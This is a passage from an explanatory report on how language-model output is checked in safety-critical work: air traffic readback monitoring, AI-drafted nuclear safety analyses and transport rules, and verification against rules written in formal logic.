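- extreme, meaning two or more critical items wrong at once.

Each model had to decide whether the readback was correct, identify any error and assign a level. Four general-purpose models, given no examples, made the first decision correctly 72 to 79 percent of the time. That is a modest result, because 700 of the 1,000 readbacks contained an error, so rejecting every readback would have scored 70 percent.

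Chang and colleagues also counted how often a model chose a danger level below the true one. GPT-4o-mini did so for 45.9 percent of the readbacks and qwen-plus for 4.9 percent. Since a model cannot understate the danger of a correct readback, GPT-4o-mini understated the danger of about two thirds of the 700 errors. Testing only extraction would not have revealed the difference between the two models, because their geometric scores for extraction were nearly equal (0.338 and 0.343).

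A companion score that accounts for how many levels the model was off by shows that GPT-4o-mini was usually only one level too low. Calling a critical error "high" and calling a high-level error "correct" both count as one level, but only the first might still alert a controller. A model that called every readback extreme would also get a good result, because it would never understate a danger, but its alarms would be useless. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this before further training. It understated only 3.1 percent of cases but assigned the right level to just 24.4 percent.

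Missing conditions were particularly hard to classify. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.08, qwen-plus 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.38, although DeepSeek reached 0.92 for readbacks with several critical errors. The controllers did not agree on how dangerous a missing condition is. Half of the 40 rated the danger high, the level used in the test, but 45 percent rated it critical or extreme. If those who gave the higher ratings were right about some clearances, the test understates the danger in those cases.

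### What examples and training improved

Across four models, worked examples doubled the average geometric score for extraction, from 0.319 to 0.638. Written rules about air traffic control raised it only to 0.421, and combining rules and examples gave 0.598, slightly less than examples alone. Examples also raised recall for conditions from 19 to 59 percent. Part of this improvement probably came from showing the models where the researchers wanted the boundaries, rather than from better understanding of the instructions.

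The researchers also fine-tuned small open models on about 2,000 labelled utterances, giving mistakes on altitudes, headings, runways and callsigns more weight than mistakes on other words. This raised Qwen3-8B's geometric score from 0.109 to 0.686, and the share of utterances from which it recovered every required item from 8.0 to 58.4 percent. Fine-tuning without the extra weight raised the two measures to 0.515 and 39.6 percent. The weighting may not explain the whole difference, because the weighted version went through the training data three times and the unweighted one twice.

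Qwen3-8B thus overtook GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had received no examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with rules and examples had the best result, with a geometric score of 0.707, but it recovered every required item in only 61.4 percent of utterances.

After further training, three small models judged whether readbacks were correct with 93 to 95 percent accuracy and chose the right severity level 91 to 94 percent of the time. They still understated the danger in 6 to 8 percent of all cases and had difficulty with missing conditions. The researchers built the training examples with the same categories of error as the test, but real pilots may make other kinds of mistakes.

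### From constructed errors to live traffic

SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, describes an earlier project that checked about 2,000 samples of radio communication and found 87 readback errors. These were too few to train a system, so the project generated 79,000 examples with errors and 50,000 without.

A test in which 70 percent of readbacks are wrong cannot show how many of a system's alarms would be real in a control room. Suppose 2 percent of live readbacks contain an error, which is within Jameel and Helmke's range. Suppose also that a monitor has the accuracy of the best model after training, 94.6 percent, and makes mistakes equally often on correct and incorrect readbacks. In 1,000 readbacks, it would flag

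20 × 0.946 ≈ 19 errors, and 980 × 0.054 ≈ 53 correct readbacks.

About one alarm in four would be real, but the monitor might still be worth having. If controllers now miss half of the 20 errors, a monitor that caught 94.6 percent of those ten would leave fewer than one uncorrected. This assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the controllers' misses, which is optimistic because a weak radio signal makes both more likely to miss an error. Controllers would also have to keep taking the alarms seriously after dozens of false ones.

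The monitor would also face problems that the test left out. Chang and colleagues gave the models accurate transcripts, but a live system would have to recognise speech first and could mistake one number for another. An alarm should also come before the pilot acts on the mistake, and GPT-5.4 took a median of 2.3 seconds to analyse an utterance, not counting speech recognition.

Newer models may do considerably better. The researchers ran the general-purpose models in April and May 2026. Cost kept them from testing every leading model then available, and they left GPT-5.4 out of the readback test, so their figures should not count as an upper limit on what language models can do. The researchers conclude that none of the tested models should go into operational use without further validation, and recommend combining stronger models with abstention, independent checks and human review.

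### Trials and regulators in 2026

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could take the controller's part. The researchers transcribed the radio calls from a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay, gave models the pilot's side of the conversation, and had them generate the controller's replies under five sets of instructions. They measured how similar the replies were to the real ones. They also had GPT-5.5 score the replies and compared its scores with those of human experts. Because the pilot's words were fixed in advance, the experiment could not show how a pilot would have reacted to a wrong instruction or whether a readback would have exposed the error.

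So far, authorities have chosen uses less directly involved in flying aircraft. SESAR 3 JU (2026) reports a project that surveyed possible uses of generative AI in air traffic management and selected one for a trial: adding searchable tags to NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway.

The U.S. Department of Transportation announced a contract in June for software that includes SMART, an AI system for planning routes and traffic flows (*MODERN SKIES*, 2026). According to FLYING, SMART predicts where the airspace will become overloaded, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) puts the cost of the wider programme at $875 million. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that AI will enter the airspace gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, *Duffy*,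 2026).

The European Union's aviation safety agency wants the evidence required for a system to increase with how much people rely on it. In a September paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people act on unchecked output where safety is at stake, the agency wants the tool to be qualified, with stricter requirements for greater risks. It adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

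A controller can verify a readback monitor's alarm by asking the pilot to repeat the instruction, but when the monitor stays silent, nobody checks whether it has missed an error. If a controller listens less carefully because the monitor is running, they are relying on it to catch errors, so it would need qualification even though a human makes every decision. Proving that it seldom misses an error would take far more than the 700 faulty readbacks in Chang and colleagues' test.

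The detailed European requirements are still under development. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA's first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and the agency plans to extend them to generative AI later. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance also considers operations in which the human user may be absent, in which case no controller would be listening for errors the software missed.

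## AI-drafted nuclear safety documents and transport safety rules

Before a nuclear reactor can operate in the United States, its owner must submit documents to a government agency showing that the reactor is safe. Government laboratories are testing whether language models can draft these documents, and the US Department of Transportation plans to use a language model to draft safety regulations. Reviewers of such documents have far more time to find an error than an air traffic controller does, but an error they miss can affect engineers' and operators' decisions for years.

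### What a safety analysis must establish

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses most American reactors, while the Department of Energy authorises those at its own sites. For a reactor at a Department of Energy site, the owner first writes a preliminary documented safety analysis. It describes the facility's design, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and identifies the equipment and management that will control them. A more comprehensive version follows before the facility starts operating.

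Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, name three requirements for nuclear safety documents. Every factual claim must be traceable to a particular place in a source document, a value must be the same wherever it appears, and each section must cover every topic the regulator's guidance lists. A missing topic or a conflict between two chapters delays approval while the regulator asks for more information.

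The design documents for DOME, a reactor test facility at Idaho National Laboratory, limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 pounds per square inch. The containment is meant to keep radioactive material inside during an accident, so the limit affects estimates of how much could escape. To verify the number, a reviewer needs to know which document it came from. If the designers change the limit, the analysts need to find every passage that depends on it.

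### Idaho's test of a Microsoft tool

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) proposed having an AI tool write DOME's preliminary safety analysis. The researchers would compare it section by section with the version the Department of Energy had already approved. Safety analysts who had not worked on the approved version would score the AI tool's version using a checklist. Finally, department staff would conduct a mock review under the criteria for real submissions.

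The test that followed was smaller. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a case study with the same main title, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside DOME. The chapter followed a new template and the approved document an old one, so the researchers could not compare them section by section. The case study also omitted the mock review.

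The tool was an unfinished Microsoft product, Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. The researchers gave it design descriptions of DOME and the reactor, engineering calculations, hazard evaluations and the industry's guidelines. The software split these documents into chunks of about 1,200 tokens and retrieved the chunks most relevant to each section. Several agents running on GPT-4o, which could also query a database of the project's design requirements, then researched, wrote and reviewed the text. GPT-4o was already old, but the government's secure cloud did not yet offer a newer model.

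The researchers also had ChatGPT and Claude write the section on the facility's major structures, and scored all three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Units and technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

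In an otherwise normal sentence, the Microsoft tool gave DOME's leakage limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly double the correct figure. No source document contained the number 10,500. If the error had reached the approved document, a building that leaked almost twice as much as its designers allowed could have passed its test.

ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically in an emergency. Claude's perfect scores also deserve some caution, because its description of the protection system mentions "2-out-of-4" voting, in which two of four channels must detect a problem, but lists only three channels. The design documents may explain the discrepancy, but a reviewer would have to ask about it, and Sinha Roy and colleagues do not comment on it.

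When the researchers lowered the minimum relevance of a retrieved chunk from 80 to 20 percent, the draft included more features that nuclear plants often have, such as a secondary control centre, but that the project's documents didn't clearly support. At 100 percent, the draft stayed close to its sources but omitted the wind and snow loads that the 80 percent version had included. A setting that reduces fabrication can therefore increase omissions. However, the researchers seem to have run most settings only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

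### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter that the Microsoft tool had written. The chapter described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other types of reactor. It also gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum that DOME can host. The analysts found few numerical values and no clear boundaries between systems. Some values were missing because nobody had finalised them for the hypothetical reactor, and others because they were in tables and images that the software could not process.

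Other faults were easier to see. The chapter repeated itself, defined the same acronyms several times and contained leftover instructions and parts of messages between the AI agents. The function that checks the whole document for consistency was not working during the test.

The analysts still considered the chapter a useful starting point and estimated that it could save about 50 percent of the time needed to write one by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues call this saving "demonstrated", but they did not time anyone correcting the draft and finishing the chapter. They conclude that the approach is feasible and the draft acceptable as a first version, and they plan to use the tool on another Idaho project, the LOTUS test bed.

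Checking could use up much of that saving. Suppose an analyst needs 200 hours to write a chapter with 600 figures and references, and an AI draft halves that time. Spending all 100 saved hours on checking would allow ten minutes per item. That may be enough if every item links to the right page of its source, but not if the analyst has to search for the page.

### Fifty-three sections for a research reactor

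Mandelli and colleagues, also at Idaho National Laboratory, designed their system around traceability. They tested it on a safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. The system records each passage's document, page and section, and keeps this record attached when it uses the passage in a draft.

The system searches by meaning and by exact words, then combines the two rankings. A passage's score is

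Σ w / (60 + r + 1)

where r is its rank in each search, counting from zero, and w is 1.0 for meaning and 1.5 for exact words. A passage that comes first for exact words and tenth for meaning scores 1.5/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0389. With the ranks reversed it would score about 0.0378. The extra weight favours exact matches, which matter for regulation numbers and the names of physical quantities. The system also adds related information from a graph of links between documents, standards and reactor parts.

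Before drafting, the software warns analysts when it has found too little evidence on a required topic. Several guardrails then apply to the draft, but each can let some errors through.

| Guardrail | How it works | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | The model must cite a retrieved passage for every factual claim | A real passage that does not support the claim |
| Gap markers | The model writes "information not available" if the sources do not cover a topic | A gap that the model fills with facts about another reactor |
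| Similarity check | Software flags sentences with a similarity below 0.30 to every retrieved passage | A sentence that matches its source except for one number |
| Second model (optional) | Another model judges the flagged sentences | Any error in an unflagged sentence |
| Conflict scan | Software looks for values that differ between sections | A wrong value that appears only once |

The false leakage limit for DOME would probably have passed the similarity check because the sentence containing it closely resembled the correct one, so the second model would never have examined it. A program that compared each number in the draft with the numbers in the cited passage would be better suited to catching this kind of error.

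The first run took about 90 minutes. The model drafted 47 of the report's 53 sections, and 28 of those drafts contained a total of 201 gap markers. Mandelli and colleagues consider the markers a success because a human author might have written the text without mentioning that information was missing, and the team now knew which documents to look for. They do not report how many gaps the model failed to mark.

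Two sections contained errors about the reactor's fuel. One described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium, and the other omitted its unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. In both cases, the search had returned NRC guidance for other types of reactor. The paper reports four critical factual errors in its summary of results but describes only these two.

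The remaining six sections covered systems that the AGN-201M lacks, such as emergency core cooling. Analysts can mark a system as absent, and the software then inserts a short statement instead of using the model to write about it. They had not yet done so for these systems, and the first run produced false information about them. The Microsoft tool had produced the same kind of error. Its case study does not specify whether those false details came from retrieved documents or from the model's training.

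The team changed the instructions and settings, redrafted nine sections, and reports that no unsupported claims remained. The conflict scan found three values that differed between chapters, including the reactor's rated power, for which one source gave the figure from before a licence amendment. The scan compares values as text, so it would also flag 500 pounds per square inch and 3.45 megapascals as a conflict, although they are the same pressure. Mandelli and colleagues say little about how they reviewed the 47 sections, so "no unsupported claims" may only mean that they fixed every error they noticed.

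### The Energy Department's plan

Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that Gordian, a tool from Everstar, converted preliminary safety documents into a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. According to the Department of Energy, a team of people would need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter considered it comparable to a normal first draft.

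The department's nuclear energy office intends to have AI write drafts and experts refine and review them. Experts also wrote the instructions that Gordian follows, including a rule that everything it writes must have a citation. Next, the office wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, a working group with the NRC, and a pilot using approved safety documents in a secure environment.

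Gordian had difficulty distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700 and 750 degrees and has a safety limit of 800. A draft that gave 800 as the top of the operating range would remove the margin between normal operation and the limit. The number would still be traceable to the right document, but the draft would misstate what it means.

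### The argument for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that operators must show that they can control a plant's risks and must take responsibility for them. It says that language models are often inaccurate, invent information and overgeneralise scientific findings, and that even a tiny error in this field could lead to catastrophe.

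Most of AI Now's evidence concerns language models in general, such as a test of short factual questions and a study of scientific summaries. It also cites a news report claiming that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, but the proof behind that claim does not apply to a system that can decline to answer. The Idaho projects are more relevant and partly support AI Now. In those projects, models with access to the right documents still gave a false leakage limit and named the wrong kind of fuel.

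Supporters of AI drafting reply that the current process is slow and expensive. Sinha Roy and colleagues point out that the NRC's review of an application from the reactor company NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than 125 years of work for one person. Supporters add that experts will still review every draft, so a model's mistake need not reach the final document.

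The NuScale figure is weaker support than it seems because it measures the regulator's work, not the applicant's. Faster drafting would shorten the NRC's review only if the documents were also easier to check. If applicants submitted more pages or less careful ones, the review could take longer. The mock review in the 2025 proposal could have provided some evidence about the effect on review time.

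The evaluations show that AI drafts contain serious errors and that experts can find some of them, but not how many the experts missed, which matters more for a decision about a ban. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the serious errors, though nuclear analysts have more time and several rounds of review. A better test would be to plant known errors in AI-drafted and human-written chapters, give the chapters to analysts who did not know which was which, and record the errors found and the hours spent. Until someone runs this test with current models, the case for relying on expert review and AI Now's assumption that banning AI would make the final documents safer both remain unproven.

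### Twenty minutes for a transport rule

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. The department had presented the plan to more than 100 employees in December 2025. Staff recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work.

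For the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency publishes to announce a planned rule and ask for public comments. Such a notice usually contains a preamble, which explains the agency's reasons, and the proposed legal text, which is the only part companies would have to obey if it became law. One employee recalled that the legal text seemed to be missing from Gemini's version.

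According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said in January that it wanted "good enough" and did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. He said that Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should take 30 days from the first idea to a draft ready for White House review. He added, "We're flooding the zone." The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

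Some staff feared that errors could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths, and that their own work would shrink to proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department also had fewer people to catch mistakes. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

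The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad", but courts take them seriously. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. A plausible but false sentence in the preamble could therefore lead a court to strike down the whole rule. Ascher also argues that officials must confirm the reasoning themselves, not simply approve a model's output, though he acknowledges that no court has tested this argument.

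### What has happened since

Other agencies have adopted similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an April article on Harvard's law journals site, mentions a Treasury Department tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to repeal. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that several agencies are using or testing AI, mainly to handle public comments, and that former officials expect legal challenges.

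Using AI to sort public comments is easier to defend than using it to draft rules. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a July panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). But another speaker, Jonathan Walter, warned that officials could tell an AI tool to ignore any comment that mentioned race or gender.

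Under the Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026), oversight increases with how often people use a system and how lasting and serious its effects are. A safety regulation can last for decades and affect millions of people, so by that standard, using AI to draft one should receive some of the closest oversight. The department also promises in the policy to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

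An inventory entry for "drafting regulations" would not show which regulations AI had drafted. The law professor Bridget Dooling says that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rules, in the abstract of a forthcoming article published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI helped draft it therefore cannot tell which rules qualify. Courts also normally presume that officials have done their work properly, which makes it harder to find out who or what wrote the text. A student advocacy group sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to learn how much it uses AI in rulemaking.

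### What reviewers can check a rule against

A reviewer who doubts DOME's leakage limit can check it in the design document. Reviewers can also check some statements in a new regulation, but nobody can look up whether its central requirement is right. For example, if Gemini drafts a rule that requires companies to inspect a certain type of gas pipeline every five years, reviewers can't look up whether five years is the right interval.

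| Statement in the draft | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|
| DOME may leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres per second | The design document |
| The AGN-201M uses low-enriched uranium | The reactor's fuel records |
| Congress has authorised the department to set inspection intervals | The statute |
| This type of pipeline leaked 40 times last year | Accident reports |
| Companies must inspect the pipeline every five years | No single source |

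Accident reports and engineering studies can show that inspecting every three years instead of every five would prevent more leaks and cost more, but they can't settle how much companies should have to spend to prevent a leak. Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that people should make such value judgments. If the department's staff only proofread the model's draft, they might accept a five-year interval because nothing about it looks wrong, and the model would in effect have made the decision.

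A nuclear draft usually describes decisions that engineers have already made, while a model that drafts a rule from a few keywords has to supply the decision as well. The contrast is not absolute, because nuclear analysts must judge which accidents to consider, and a traceable figure is still wrong if the original calculation was wrong.

Skerry also expects that checking the evidence an AI tool gathers for a rule, and searching for what it left out, would take longer than having experts gather it. She gives no measurements, and her objection would not apply if people gathered the evidence. Officials could study it, settle on five years and record their reasons before asking Gemini for the wording. They could then compare the draft with their own decision, much as an analyst compares a safety chapter with a design document. This would take longer than 20 minutes, but delaying a needed rule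 also does harm if pipelines leak in the meantime. Officials could also write the five-year requirement in formal logic so that software could check companies' inspection schedules against it, though this would not show whether five years was the right choice.

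## Checking output against rules written in formal logic

A program that checks a pipeline inspection schedule against a rule written in formal logic gives the same result every time. Companies and researchers want to check language models' output this way. Their systems differ mainly in how much of a rule's meaning the formal version captures and whether a person or another language model writes that version.

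### Blocking tokens that break the format

The simplest systems work while the model is generating text. The developer describes the permitted format in a grammar, which defines which symbols can follow one another. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, explain how software converts a grammar into an automaton, which moves from one state to another with each token. Before the model picks a token, the software works out which ones the grammar allows:

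allowed tokens = { y : δ(s, y) is defined }

Here s is the current state, and δ(s, y) is the state that token y would lead to. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, so the model cannot pick those tokens.

A hospital might use this method to get dates of birth in the form YYYY-MM-DD. After "1958-1", the next character can only be 0, 1 or 2, because no month has a number above 12. *Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a pattern for such dates that excludes month 13 and day 32 but still accepts 1958-02-31, which does not exist. A stricter pattern could exclude that date, but it would still accept real dates that are not the patient's birthday.

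Blocking tokens can replace a right answer with a wrong one. For example, an allergy field might allow only "none", "penicillin" or "latex" when the patient is allergic to ibuprofen. Suppose the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 95 percent, "none" 3 percent and the other two 1 percent each. The software blocks "ibuprofen" and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent, so the model picks "none" 60 percent of the time. The record is then valid in form but could harm the patient. Adding "other" to the list would prevent this error.

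Ma and colleagues call the general problem distribution distortion and warn that it can push a model towards the shortest text the grammar allows, which may leave out most of the content. One remedy estimates which tokens can still lead to a likely ending, but it takes too much computing time for very long documents. Their system therefore enforces only structure during generation and checks meaning afterwards.

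### Safety rules with unsupported limits

Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, asked language models to correct a rule for an automated driving system. The system has to keep a car in its lane. A rule of this kind predicts from the driving conditions whether it will succeed, for example:

(distance to the car ahead < 5) and (speed > 0)

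An older program had produced the original rule, which was inconsistent with 27 of 198 simulated runs. The researchers gave eight model versions the rule, a grammar and evidence from the runs. All eight returned a rule consistent with every run.

Some of the corrected rules contained limits that the car's stated operating conditions did not support. For instance, a model might change 0 < ARG1 to 0 < ARG1 < 8, where ARG1 is one of the input variables. The grammar allows both versions, and the second looks more cautious. In a rule that predicts success, the new limit only means that the rule gives no verdict when ARG1 is 8 or more, but in a rule that predicts failure, it would remove the warning for those values.

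Experts rated what share of each rule's conditions was justified. GPT-5 in thinking mode scored 1.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2, although Claude's rule followed the grammar and its explanation received the top mark. Agreement with the 198 runs did not reveal the unsupported limits either, because the models had based their corrections on those runs.

The researchers put the grammar in the prompt but did not block tokens that violated it. One DeepSeek version wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets. Blocking would have prevented that error, but not the limit of 8. The study covered only one rule for one driving system, and newer models have replaced those it tested.

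### From a written policy to a verdict

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks what an answer claims. A company can use it to compare a chatbot's answers with a staff handbook or refund policy before customers see them. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, described the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues report further results in a later version with the same title. It has four steps:

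1. A language model reads the policy in sections and turns it into variables, such as the number of months someone has worked, and logical rules that connect them.
2. Experts can review, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts about the user, and claims, which are what the answer asserts. By default, all three translations must mean the same.
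4. A solver tests each claim against the rules and premises.

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true at the same time. It first looks for values that fit the rules and premises and make the claim true, then for values that fit them and make the claim false. The two results determine the verdict.

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
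| Yes | No | Valid: the claim follows from the policy |
| No | Yes | Invalid: the claim conflicts with the policy |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable: the policy and premises leave it undecided |
| No | No | Impossible: the premises or rules contradict one another |

An and colleagues show the benefit of this search with an invented park. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 percent tax is then added to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no, because (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 is $35.75. But visitors can also pay partly with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of admission and reduce the senior discount to 25 percent. With 15 credits, the total is $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's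 answer.

### A worker asks about leave

Consider a company that grants parental leave to employees with at least 12 months' employment and at least 1,250 hours of work. A worker with 14 months and 1,200 hours asks whether she is eligible, and the chatbot says yes. The service would translate this as:

- rule: eligible = (months ≥ 12 and hours ≥ 1,250)
- premises: months = 14, hours = 1,200
- claim: eligible = true

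The worker meets the first condition but not the second, so the rule makes "eligible" false. No values fit the rule, the premises and the claim together. The solver therefore returns the verdict "invalid" and the rule that the claim broke, which the chatbot can use to correct its answer.

Now suppose the model translating the policy wrote "or" instead of "and". Fourteen months would then be enough to make "eligible" true, and the check would label the same wrong answer "valid". AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* recommends showing valid answers to the user and keeping the supporting rules as proof. In this case, the company would keep a logically correct proof based on a rule that misstates its policy.

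A rule can also be too weak to catch an error. The AWS documentation recommends writing most rules as "if … then" and gives a parental leave rule as an example. Such a rule establishes who is eligible but does not exclude anyone else.

| Rule in the system | Verdict on "eligible" at 14 months and 1,200 hours |
|---|---|
| Eligible exactly when months ≥ 12 **and** hours ≥ 1,250 | Invalid |
| If months ≥ 12 **and** hours ≥ 1,250, then eligible | Satisfiable |
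| Eligible exactly when months ≥ 12 **or** hours ≥ 1,250 | Valid |

Having three models translate the conversation would not reveal the mistaken "or", because it is in the policy rule, which the service translated earlier. All three models could correctly record 14 months, 1,200 hours and a claim of eligibility. To find the mistake, someone has to review the rules. The service helps by linking each rule to its source sentences and generating test cases. One case might show a worker with 14 months and 1,200 hours as eligible, which a personnel manager should recognise as wrong. But in one of An and colleagues' tests, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take about 49 hours to read at two minutes each.

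The software can also mistranslate the conversation. If the worker says she has been there two years, the software must convert this to 24 months. According to the AWS documentation, the descriptions of the variables affect translation accuracy more than anything else. A "valid" verdict covers only the parts the software translated. In AWS's example, a student wants to hand in homework late using a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might approve the request.

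### What 99 percent soundness measures

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents. They had created the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition. They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and used policy rules that nobody had vetted. The service approved ten wrong answers. The researchers define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

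soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4 percent

A checker that approved nothing would flag 100 percent of errors. Amazon's service came fairly close to approving nothing: it approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 percent. The paper calls this figure recall. For citation checkers, recall means the share of real errors flagged. By that definition, the service's recall was 98.2 percent, and its false positive rate was 85.1 percent.

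| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

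For a customer who receives an approved answer, the fourth column matters most. The service's advantage over a language model there is small, and the difference between 5.6 and 7.3 percent could be due to chance. Most of the service's higher soundness comes from approving fewer answers. An and colleagues defend this because companies can revise unapproved answers or send them to staff, while a false promise harms the customer. That is reasonable for a refund desk with enough staff, but six of every seven correct answers would need more work.

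AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper's test, the service recognised about one correct response in seven. These results are hard to reconcile, though the announcement may refer to a different test.

Revision and vetting both increased the number of approvals. On policies from six businesses, a model that rewrote rejected answers using the solver's feedback raised the approved share from 9 to 46 percent in three rounds. Many of the rewritten answers became valid because they added a missing condition. But the service's own check determined whether they were valid, so an error in its rules would affect the revised answers too.

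The researchers also spent several hours vetting rules for Ryanair's refund policy. Before vetting, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced tools that reduce this manual effort and acknowledged that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

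The Ryanair policy shows why vetting takes so long. One passage denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later one grants them to passengers whom the airline refused to let board. A human reader treats the second as an exception to the first. The software had turned them into two rules without exceptions, which contradict each other when someone is denied boarding, so a question from such a passenger produced "impossible". The policy also offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. The airline has to decide what it meant, because translating the policy into logic cannot settle that.

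### Finding errors in the translation

A solver can expose a mistranslated rule if someone separately writes down what the rule must guarantee. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a study by employees of the health company Waymark, did this with published medical guidelines. In one example, severe high blood pressure in pregnancy needs urgent treatment if the upper reading is at least 160 or the lower at least 110. The researchers deliberately replaced "or" with "and" and used the solver to check whether the faulty rule still treated every patient who needed it. The solver returned an example of a patient with only one high reading who would go untreated.

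The same study compared a solver with other checkers on 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violated a stated safety requirement. The solver found all 612 and raised no false alarms. GPT-5.5 did equally well, but took 5.9 seconds per item against the solver's 3 milliseconds. Running a thousand random tests per item missed 43 violations. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.5's perfect score weakens the argument that solvers find more errors, but argue that the solver's advantage is a proof covering every possible input. The proof still depended on correct software, since an early version of their checker briefly reported "safe" when the solver had run out of time.

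Like most company policies, the leave example has no second statement to compare with the rule. Comparing several translations of the same sentence into logic can help. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that formalising medical-device requirements repeatedly exposed hidden ambiguities. But when translations differ, someone must still choose between them, and the most common one may be wrong.

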